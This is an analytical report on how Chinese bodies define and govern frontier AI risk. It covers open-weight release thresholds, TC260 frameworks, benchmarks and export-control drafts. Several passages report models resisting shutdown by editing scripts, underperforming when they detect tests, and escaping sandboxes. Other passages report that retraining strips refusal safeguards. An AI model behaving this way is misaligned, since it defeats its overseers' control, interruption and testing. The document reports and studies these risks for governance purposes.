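Tse and colleagues want thresholds set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for models that stay on their developers' servers. They give three reasons, one for each part of the E-T-C analysis.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can obtain them, which increases the number of potential threat sources. The model could be deployed almost anywhere, from a hospital to a criminal operation, and the developer usually can't see where. Ordinary users may not know how to remove its safeguards, but a professional team can do so and publish the altered version for others to use.

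The third reason concerns capability. A company that hosts a model can evaluate it as customers will use it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues say, the developer has to consider the most that a well-funded attacker could get it to do with further training. Refusal training gives little protection against such an attacker, because further training on a few harmful examples can undo it. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, has proved just as fragile. In one study, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

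An open-weight model could therefore refuse every dangerous question in China's filing tests and answer them all a week later, after someone retrained it.

Tse and colleagues have more confidence in removing dangerous material from the training data, because later users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. But someone can still give the model dangerous documents to read.

#### Why societal resilience is the fourth dimension

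The companion adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience (R), which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Examples include strong cybersecurity, public education about misinformation, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. A release crosses the threshold when the risk it creates (determined by E, T and C together) exceeds the risk a society can absorb (determined by R).

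Resilience matters more for open-weight models because their developers have given up most other means of limiting harm. Openness can also increase resilience, since hospitals and security teams can inspect a model and use it for their own defence, though it is unclear whether they adapt faster than attackers do.

The weakness of this idea is that "society" has no obvious boundary. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the society that receives a model, but people everywhere can download the model. A developer in Beijing might reasonably judge that Chinese banks can cope with a new hacking model, while a small hospital abroad can't. Using the least resilient society as the standard would be cautious, but it might rule out many releases that do far more good than harm.

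#### Zones for releases that nobody can reverse

| Zone | Decision under the companion |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights in full, with documentation and monitoring of feedback. The risk must be acceptable even for versions with the safeguards removed |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or give access only to certain users, while reviewing whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

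The yellow zone is where hosted and open-weight models differ most. Developers can usually add safeguards to a hosted model and proceed, but they have to hold back the weights of an open-weight model, at least for a while. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving security partners access before it published them.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can't recall it. Sites that host downloads can check users and remove dangerous versions, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

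How carefully a developer should evaluate a model depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that beats them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. The comparison concerns "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues recognise that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

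### Concordia's monitoring results

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeatedly tests models from different developers so that people can compare them over time. It launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covered 15 developers in 2025, compared the highest risk index reached in each area with the highest a year earlier. The highest index rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, a far larger change than the first results had shown.

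The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability, since OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored low despite being among the most capable. A rising index could therefore mean that models have become more capable, that their safeguards have weakened, or both. The results for early 2026, which Concordia AI published in May, showed that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

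Part of the severalfold rise may be due to the new version of the platform, if Concordia AI changed its tests or calculations. An increase is still consistent with the earlier results and with the laboratory's finding that newer models were better at persuasion. Crossing the threshold had no legal consequences for any developer, and the filing rules do not require the CAC to look at the index.

### Voluntary status, thresholds and self-testing

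A developer that ignores the framework faces no consequences. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models made up almost half of the first test set, did not answer a survey for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 company grades. The institute, an American organisation that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, also had no way to make them reply. Z.AI has been more open. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that the company had disclosed more than before about how it assesses risk.

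The voluntary approach has the advantage of speed. The framework went from version 1.0 to version 2.0 in a year, and the open-weight companion followed four months later. An official standard would probably have taken longer. Speed matters because models change quickly, and an outdated test that people still trust can be worse than no test.

The thresholds are harder to defend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which has a contributor from Concordia AI, notes that most frontier AI developers use capability as a stand-in for risk. Established risk management instead starts with explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Nobody can yet say how much more likely a blackout becomes when a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking puzzles instead of 40%.

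The Shanghai framework is better than many on this point, because its red lines describe outcomes and its E-T-C analysis covers who would use an ability and where. But the evidence comes mostly from ability tests, and assigning a zone based on a score takes judgement. The companion recommends a "holistic judgment" over a separate test for each dimension, and it gives no figure for how much lower the triggers for open-weight models should be. Two honest assessors could therefore put the same model in different zones, which is tolerable in guidance but would cause problems in a law that can stop a release.

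The framework leaves a developer to analyse its own model, choose its zone and decide whether to release it, even though a red result could set the company back by months. In principle, an outside tester removes this conflict of interest. The laboratory was an outside tester in its 2025 and 2026 rounds of testing, which covered only models made by others. It also develops its own models, the Intern (书生) series, but did not include them in either round.

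Concordia AI's platform is another check on developers, but Concordia AI wrote the companion with Z.AI, a company in the field it monitors. There is no evidence that this affected its results, but a regulator relying on them would want other testers to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues think an audit of an open-weight model has to include attempts to retrain it for harm, so those testers would also need full access to the weights. Testing only through a chat window would miss the abilities that retraining brings out, and frontier models are increasingly able to detect testing.

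## 2024 to 2026: how official bodies describe the strongest models

The closest official counterpart to the Shanghai framework is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee has published a version every September since 2024, and all three are non-binding guidance. They list many of the dangers that English-language writers associate with frontier AI, and since 2025 they have graded risk partly by how intelligent a system is. But TC260 has not created a separate category for the most capable models.

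### Version 1.0: a threshold without a number

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, provides the English text (SESEC, 2024). The framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. The risks included AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Six months earlier, TC260-003, the technical document for filing reviews, had warned of similar dangers but included no tests for them.

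Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the new framework as having "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". This fairly describes the risks the framework covers, but TC260 had not defined any frontier models.

Version 1.0 recommended registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability had reached a certain threshold, along with systems in particular industries. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, did not say whether "computing power" meant the computation used to train a model or the hardware that runs it, and named no test of reasoning. The CAC did not adopt this recommendation in its filing system, which still depends on whether a service is available to the public.

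AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) as "enacted". This status does not imply that companies have to obey the framework.

### Version 2.0: from grading systems to grading risks

In September 2025, TC260 added a third group of risks to its AI Safety Governance Framework, covering AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy energy use. Version 1.0 had only introduced the idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 2.0 instead graded risks on five levels, based on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

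In their Carnegie Endowment analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

Other official documents from that autumn were less ambitious. On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies that classifies and grades incidents. These grades apply after something has gone wrong and don't help a developer decide whether to release a model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. The government's arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the white paper left out the other ways in which AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

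### The words for strong models in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee worked under the CAC's guidance. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The framework isn't a rule, but its wording is therefore good evidence of how the regulator prefers to describe AI.

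TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a Chinese half and an English half. No chapter, section or appendix heading in either half contains 前沿 or "frontier". The preface, the principles and the first part of the risk list use several other terms for strong models:

| Term | English | What TC260 uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| 基础大模型 | Foundation large model | Progress in long-range planning, memory and complex reasoning |
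| 大模型 | Large model | Rapid gains in reasoning about code, which make cyberattacks easier |
| 先进模型 | Advanced model | Models that repeatedly completed simulated cyberattacks and broke out of test environments |
| 个别模型 | Certain individual models | Models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities from testers |
| 基础模型 | Foundation model | Models whose "hallucinated" decisions could make a robot injure someone |

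先进模型 (advanced model) is the closest of these terms to "frontier model", because it compares a model with others of its time. The drafters used it where they needed a narrower term than 大模型, since most models called 大模型 could not have carried out a multi-step attack on their own. But they used it to report test results and didn't define it in that passage, and the document has no chapter of definitions.

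The English half also doesn't always translate a Chinese term the same way. The Chinese table of contents uses 衍生安全风险 for both the third group of risks and the measures against them, while the English one uses "secondary safety risks" for the group and "derivative safety risks" for the measures. Term counts therefore have to be based on the Chinese text.

### Self-improvement and deception

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 treats the speed of AI progress as a risk in itself. It says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves (自我递归提升), and calls for vigilance about whether the technology could move beyond human foresight and control. In the principles, it calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks (灾难性风险) and lists human survival among the things to protect.

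The section on models is more specific. A model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse users' instructions. A box cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- A model that had been told to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
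- A model that realised it was in a test deliberately did worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a better assessment.
- A model trying to raise its test score exploited a flaw in its isolated environment and broke into real outside systems.

TC260 names no model or company in the box. It concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and weakens safety testing. Weaker testing also affects the framework's own grading, because a model that hides its abilities could get too low a grade.

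TC260 sorts risks by where they arise, which spreads these dangers across all three groups of risk. Deceiving testers is an inherent risk, an autonomous cyberattack is an application risk, and escape from human control is a derivative risk, in the same group as damage to ecosystems and social structures. Readers therefore have to gather TC260's views on the strongest models from several chapters. Sorting risks this way also keeps a danger on the list regardless of how a model ranks against others.

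TC260 also sees different safety problems in open and closed models. It criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that the developer designs alone. Its concerns about open models, also covered in the open-weight companion document, are that users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot fix every copy.

### Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale

Version 3.0 grades risk on the same three dimensions as version 2.0: application scenario (应用场景), level of intelligence (智能化水平) and scale of use (应用规模). The list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so assessors may add others. They grade the risk first and then choose measures to match. The grading principles, in Appendix 1, take up three pages of the Chinese half, and the appendix on agents takes up nine.

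Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework puts more weight than earlier versions on grading risks and matching measures to each grade, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR that includes interviews with experts.

TC260 has also been turning the idea into a national standard. On 15 July 2026 it released a draft on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, says the draft is for developers and operators of AI applications and involves two steps.

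1. **Classification.** The developer or operator identifies the types of risk from the setting (such as finance or health care), the task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and the application's "intelligence capabilities", meaning how capable and autonomous it is.
2. **Grading.** It then considers how likely each risk is and how severe the effects would be. The overall grade follows the highest and strictest result.

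The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. In English, SESEC calls the first three levels in version 2.0 low, moderate and considerable, so the two scales are probably the same in Chinese. The top four levels match the scale that Chinese law uses for emergencies, from 一般 (general) to 特别重大 (extraordinarily major).

| Text | Status | What it grades | How |
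|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Guidance | AI systems | The idea only |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | AI risks | Scenario, intelligence and scale; five levels |
| Emergency guide (2025) | Guidance | AI incidents | After something has happened |
| Draft standard (July 2026) | Draft, probably to be recommended | AI applications | Likelihood and severity; five levels |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | AI risks | Scenario, intelligence, scale and possibly more |

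"Level of intelligence" is the closest these official texts come to a capability category. The draft standard explains the term most clearly, but it combines autonomy and capability, which can vary independently. A mediocre agent with permission to move money is highly autonomous but not very capable. A leading model that only answers questions in a chat window has little autonomy, but it might explain how to attack a bank better than the agent could carry out an attack by itself. A single score for intelligence would not show which kind of danger an application poses.

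In the draft standard, a model's intelligence also affects its risk level only indirectly. Intelligence helps to identify the types of risk, while likelihood and severity determine the level. A very capable model would reach the top level only if the assessor could describe a severe enough harm and thought it likely enough.

The draft's focus on applications matters even more. Suppose a school uses a leading model as a homework helper, a power company lets the same model operate part of its grid, and the developer keeps a copy for research. The power company's application should get a much higher grade than the school's, because a mistake there could leave a city without electricity. But a pupil who got past the safeguards could misuse the same underlying ability. The developer's copy might have no application to grade, although it could be the most dangerous of the three if someone stole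 it.

Scale of use is a weak criterion here, as it is in the "critical AI" tier of Zhang Linghan's draft law, because a newly released model has no users yet. And once its weights are public, nobody can reliably count its users.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed something closer to a category based on capability. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, their paper proposes sorting open-source models into three tiers by ability and by how far the models can spread. The top tier would be for highly capable models that would pose a serious threat if misused. They also want a permanent centre to assess such models with common methods and standards, which would make the centre responsible for defining "highly capable".

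China Briefing expects the draft to become a recommended standard (GB/T), as most standards of this type do, and thinks the grades could later become the basis for stricter filing, assessment or licensing. That is possible, but nothing in the draft requires it. China Briefing also says comments are due by 13 September 2027, which it describes as an unusually long wait. The year is probably a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, a common comment period for Chinese standards.

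### Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick

Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) republishes a state broadcaster interview in which the law scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework, which is not mandatory law, a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use to judge companies. He added that following it could win customers' trust. Wen teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, where Zhang also works.

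A standard without penalties can still matter to a company that needs the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot. But an official who wanted to hold back a powerful model because of its abilities would need to find a legal basis elsewhere.

In CNR's report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described how the testing might combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and with reviews and spot checks by regulators, and how the tests might change as the technology does. This would be better than relying on the developer alone, but a model that can recognise a test might fool third parties and regulators as well.

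Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said there was still no regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components, or the strength of safeguards. Like the filing tests, these areas concern tampering and safeguards, not dangerous capabilities.

### TC260's working group on AI safety

TC260 had already announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. A group for emerging technologies had previously handled most of its AI work, along with subjects such as quantum computing.

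Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results.

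The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were more conventional:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- human-like interactive services
- agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

The list does not include tests for dangerous capabilities, though work on agents could involve some. The first item led to the July draft standard. Zhou's appointment gives the Shanghai framework a route into official standards, but TC260 has not yet adopted the framework's red and yellow lines. Concordia AI expected one of the group's early tasks to be updating the 2025 plan for AI safety standards, which TC260 had not revised since version 2.0. The updated plan would be a better guide to the group's intentions than the chair's remarks.

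### What the CAICT and MIIT benchmarks test

On 10 February 2026, CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, added frontier risks to its safety tests when it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The original tests, launched in 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The new version adds three dimensions, which Concordia AI calls frontier safety, scenario safety and safety in emerging applications such as agents.

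The frontier dimension covers model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This is one of the few places where a body close to a Chinese ministry uses "frontier" for severe risk and not just for new research. As in the Shanghai framework, "frontier" describes the risks, not the models.

CAICT has been slower to publish results on these subjects than to add them to the benchmark. Its published tests in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, which was less than it had planned. The first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents produced little harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow. CAICT also doesn't name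 the models it tests, so customers and foreign governments can't use the results to find out which Chinese models are dangerous.

A late 2025 report from a "major state-affiliated think tank" may help explain the slow start. The think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. It had also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank was probably CAICT, which published tests of coding models that year. Official attitudes had changed by September 2026. Four days before the release of version 3.0, a Concordia AI headline reported that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

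A second institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is building a different benchmark. On 13 July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help, saying that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

| | CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | The research centre's benchmark |
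|---|---|---|
| Stage | Released in February 2026 | Recruiting partners in July 2026 |
| Scope | Content, attacks, applications, frontier risks, particular industries, agents | Content, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy, trustworthiness |
| Loss of control and dangerous misuse | In the frontier dimension | Not among the six dimensions |
| Results | Anonymous, on some of the risks | None at the time of the report |

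The centre plans to cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing tests in TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 have the same numbers of risks and categories, so the centre is probably using their list. It will use automated stress tests and human oversight to look for hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). This kind of benchmark could help a company prepare for filing, but officials could not use it to identify the most capable models.

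### Xi's speech of July 2026

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. People's Daily (2026), which printed the speech, has him putting four "questions of the times" (时代之问) to the audience. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, give them in English:

1. How should humans coexist with machines that begin to think?
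2. How can security be ensured when algorithms take part in decisions?
3. How can governance keep pace when technology challenges ethics?
4. How can AI benefit everyone as the divide widens?

The first two questions are the most relevant to loss of control. Xi asked about "machines" and "algorithms" in general, not just the most capable models. In the same part of the speech, he said AI brings enormous opportunity as well as challenges for governance.

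TC260's Version 3.0, published two months after the speech, opens with a sentence taken almost word for word from Xi's description of AI innovation entering an unprecedentedly active period. TC260 says it wrote the new version partly to seek answers to his four questions, but it goes well beyond them in its passages on models that resist shutdown and deceive testers. In a principle on preventing loss of control, it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

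The state press still describes strong models in the older way. Chen and Gu introduce Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as a new-generation "large AI model" with 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it the world's largest open-source model by that measure. They present its size as an achievement and don't ask what happens when anyone can download such a model.

### The World Internet Conference and frontier AI

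The World Internet Conference (WIC) uses "frontier AI" much more freely. WIC runs the annual Wuzhen Summit in Zhejiang province and became an international organisation in July 2022, with headquarters in Beijing. World Internet Conference (2026) names six founders: CNCERT, the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhejiang Lab and GSMA, the international association of mobile phone operators. The first two are Chinese state bodies, and the Zhejiang provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab. WIC is therefore close to the Chinese state but is not a ministry or a regulator.

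The World Internet Conference (WIC) held a Frontier AI Models Forum at its 2025 summit, where speakers discussed how to govern and use such models, according to China Daily's *Healthy development of frontier AI models explored in Wuzhen* (2025). On the same day, WIC's AI committee released the report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which proposed a system centred on the United Nations, in line with Chinese foreign policy.

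On 20 March 2026, the day TC260 announced WG9, the committee met in Beijing with more than 50 experts, some online, to discuss a report on understanding the risks of frontier AI and coordinating its governance. The drafters wanted to compare what countries agree and disagree about, and to identify where existing rules are inadequate. They scheduled the findings for release at the Wuzhen Summit in November 2026, as the first in an annual series. The summit closed on 5 November with about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026).

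Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the programme behind both reports. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and director of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution (China Daily, 2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh is a research professor at the University of Cambridge. The Chinese name of Zeng's institute, 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院, contains 前瞻 ("forward-looking"), which is easy to confuse with 前沿 ("frontier").

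The writing team for the 2025 report came mainly from Zeng's institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the Chinese edition, Zeng, Wang and colleagues also list Zhang Linghan and contributors from Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and several foreign institutions. The committee consulted CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax, the OECD and UNESCO for the frontier AI report. Xue Lan, who also advises the State Council, spoke at the March meeting as an adviser to the committee.

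Because it involves such a wide group, WIC's work helps show what Chinese officials, companies and foreign experts can discuss together, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese regulators plan to do. WIC can't impose duties on developers, and its committee writes partly for an international audience that already uses the term "frontier AI". TC260 wrote version 3.0 mainly for the companies and departments that have to deploy AI in China, and called the same kind of system a 基础大模型 or a 先进模型.

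## Why binding rules do not use the frontier term

The Interim Measures of 2023 regulate "generative AI services" without explaining why the drafters preferred that term, so most explanations are inferred from what Chinese agencies did before and afterwards. Binding rules do not use the term 前沿人工智能 (frontier AI), and they contain no special duties for the most capable models. An explanation has to cover both facts, which are separate because an agency could create such duties under another name. In October 2026, two ministries proposed something close to that for exports.

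Timing and the CAC's mandate best explain why the 2023 rules do not use the term "frontier". China's changing position in the AI race helps explain the export proposal. The other explanations are weaker, and two fit the evidence badly.

### The export draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts for export (中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. The revised catalogue would be binding once finalised. The ministries have introduced registration before export as an interim measure.

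荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine South Reviews (南风窗), sets out the conditions. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of a 大模型 (large model) that meets any one of these:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability at a "globally leading level" (全球领先水平), which means a place in the top ten

The third condition, like the Seoul definition of frontier AI, compares a model with the best models of its time. The ministries nonetheless attached it to the ordinary term 大模型 ("large model").

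The draft also sets numerical thresholds for agents. For example, it would restrict exports of an agent's planning technology if the agent can split a job into at least 20 subtasks, split it with 80% accuracy, and complete the subtasks with a 90% success rate. Two entries name dangerous abilities directly. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

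According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks among the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release is exempt, so of these four only ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu keeps closed, clearly falls under the restrictions.

### Habit and timing

People in China were talking about 大模型 well before "frontier AI" became a regulatory term in English. The CAC approved the final text of the Interim Measures two months before Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper and almost six months before the Bletchley summit. The drafters could hardly have borrowed a category that foreign governments had not yet adopted.

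But the Measures use 生成式人工智能 (generative AI), which fits the CAC's earlier rules on synthetic content. If the drafters had chosen the term by habit, they would have used 大模型 (large model). Habit better explains texts written after 2023, such as the non-binding guidelines for government departments and the export draft, whose drafters had three years to pick up the newer term.

Chinese officials also adopt new terms when they have a use for them. In May 2023, Beijing's city government put 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) in the title of a set of support measures (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*), even though AGI was a far more speculative idea than 大模型.

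### The CAC's mandate

A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes how the CAC grew from a regulator of internet content into the country's main technology regulator between 2020 and 2022. The CAC wrote its two earlier rules to address threats to the party's control of information. Recommendation algorithms could replace the top stories chosen by officials with personalised ones, and synthetic media could make false content look real. An agency focused on controlling information would naturally regulate services that reach the public, and would have little reason to distinguish between chatbots by capability if they produce the same forbidden content.

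If mandates explain the choice of term, agencies with other jobs should use the frontier term more. Some bodies close to them do. CAICT, under MIIT, has a frontier dimension in its safety tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework for frontier risks. But Johnson reports that MIIT itself told its industrial system in June 2025 to "coordinate the layout of general large models and industry-specific large models" (统筹布局通用大模型和行业专用大模型). According to Chen, the benchmark that a second MIIT institute began building in July 2026 deals with data leaks and hallucinations. The CAC worries about the same kind of problem. The two ministries behind the export draft also wrote 大模型, though neither regulates online content.

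The agencies' mandates therefore explain what triggers the rules much better than they explain the rules' wording, because each agency attached its duties to an event it already supervised. The CAC's duties begin when the public in China can use a service. The export draft is almost the reverse. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it excludes access through APIs but covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the controls also exclude websites and mobile apps, even those that run on a controlled model.

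No Chinese agency is clearly responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, including those of the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for such evaluations. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before launch, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The bodies that discuss frontier AI most have only an advisory role, while the agencies that can issue orders focus on other work.

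### Industrial policy and the AI Plus plan

Another explanation is that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. A government with that priority would write its policies around technology that factories and hospitals can use. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, argues that Beijing implicitly rejects the idea of an arms race in which a few months' lead is decisive.

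The main evidence is the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, a set of "opinions" (意见) that directs government policy rather than a law regulating developers. Johnson says it promotes AI in science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It calls for "model-as-a-service, agent-as-a-service" (模型即服务、智能体即服务) and for scientific foundation models (科学大模型). In a later, more concrete plan for manufacturing, eight agencies set 2027 targets of three to five general large models, 1,000 industrial agents and 100 datasets, according to ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. None of these targets requires a model near the global frontier.

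Local governments add to the pressure for adoption. In measures issued in 2023, Beijing promised to pool computing power, open up training datasets and fund research on large-model algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Alvin Wang Graylin heard in Shanghai that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Only social stability gives a mayor much reason to restrain a local developer, and a mayor worried about it will probably think of protests and rumours before pathogens.

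The same priority shaped the 2023 Measures. The Carnegie Endowment links the softening of the April draft to China's weak economy and to pressure from scholars and companies, including quiet lobbying by Baidu. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The lobbying is evidence of what companies wanted, but the economy's role is a reasonable inference from timing.

Johnson rejects the view that Beijing cares only about applications. The 2023 measures in Beijing also called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. Johnson sees frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy. This is persuasive as an account of what the state funds, and it rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that Beijing doesn't notice the frontier.

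A bigger problem is that industrial policy explains why officials resisted heavier rules in general, but not why they passed over a rule aimed only at the leading developers. A government that wants rapid adoption has good reason to favor a frontier category, which could place strict duties on a few developers and spare the hundreds of companies with ordinary chatbots most of the paperwork. China's filing system instead requires a security assessment of weak and strong models alike, which is not the least burdensome way to promote wide use.

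### Whether 前沿 is too flattering

前沿 has long been a word for prized research, so it may sound odd as a label for danger. Xi used it in that older sense in October 2018, when he called on scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers" (勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区”), in Johnson's translation. A drafter who used the same word in a list of hazards might seem to be criticising research the leadership had asked for.

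This explanation is inferred from usage, and later usage counts against it. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework applies 先进模型 (advanced model) to systems that broke out of test environments, and 先进 is at least as flattering as 前沿. Chinese employers have given awards to "advanced workers" (先进工作者) for decades. The export draft makes a "globally leading level" a reason for control, although the praise is relevant there because the state wants to keep what it values. CAICT applied 前沿 itself to a set of tests for deception and loss of control.

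### China's position behind the American leaders

In mid-2023 the leading models were American. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer 2024) counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models, many of them short of money and computing power. By some measures Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4 had reached the level of GPT-4 by June 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released it, but Triolo and Schaefer thought that matching GPT-4 was much harder than matching its predecessor. A strict frontier category would have included few Chinese models, and the foreign models that qualified had not gone through filing, so a special CAC rule for the category would have applied to almost no one.

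That reason probably explains the category's omission better than suspicion of foreigners does, though there were grounds for suspicion. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said explicitly that one purpose of American chip controls was to slow Chinese companies' training of frontier models. From then on, "frontier" described models that Washington wanted both to make safe and to keep from China.

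No Chinese official appears to have given this as a reason for avoiding the term. The nearest evidence comes from private conversations Graylin reported from Shanghai in July 2026. The main grievance was export controls and blacklists, and several people argued that developers short of computing power would cut corners on testing. These complaints were about chips and trust, and did not depend on what the models were called.

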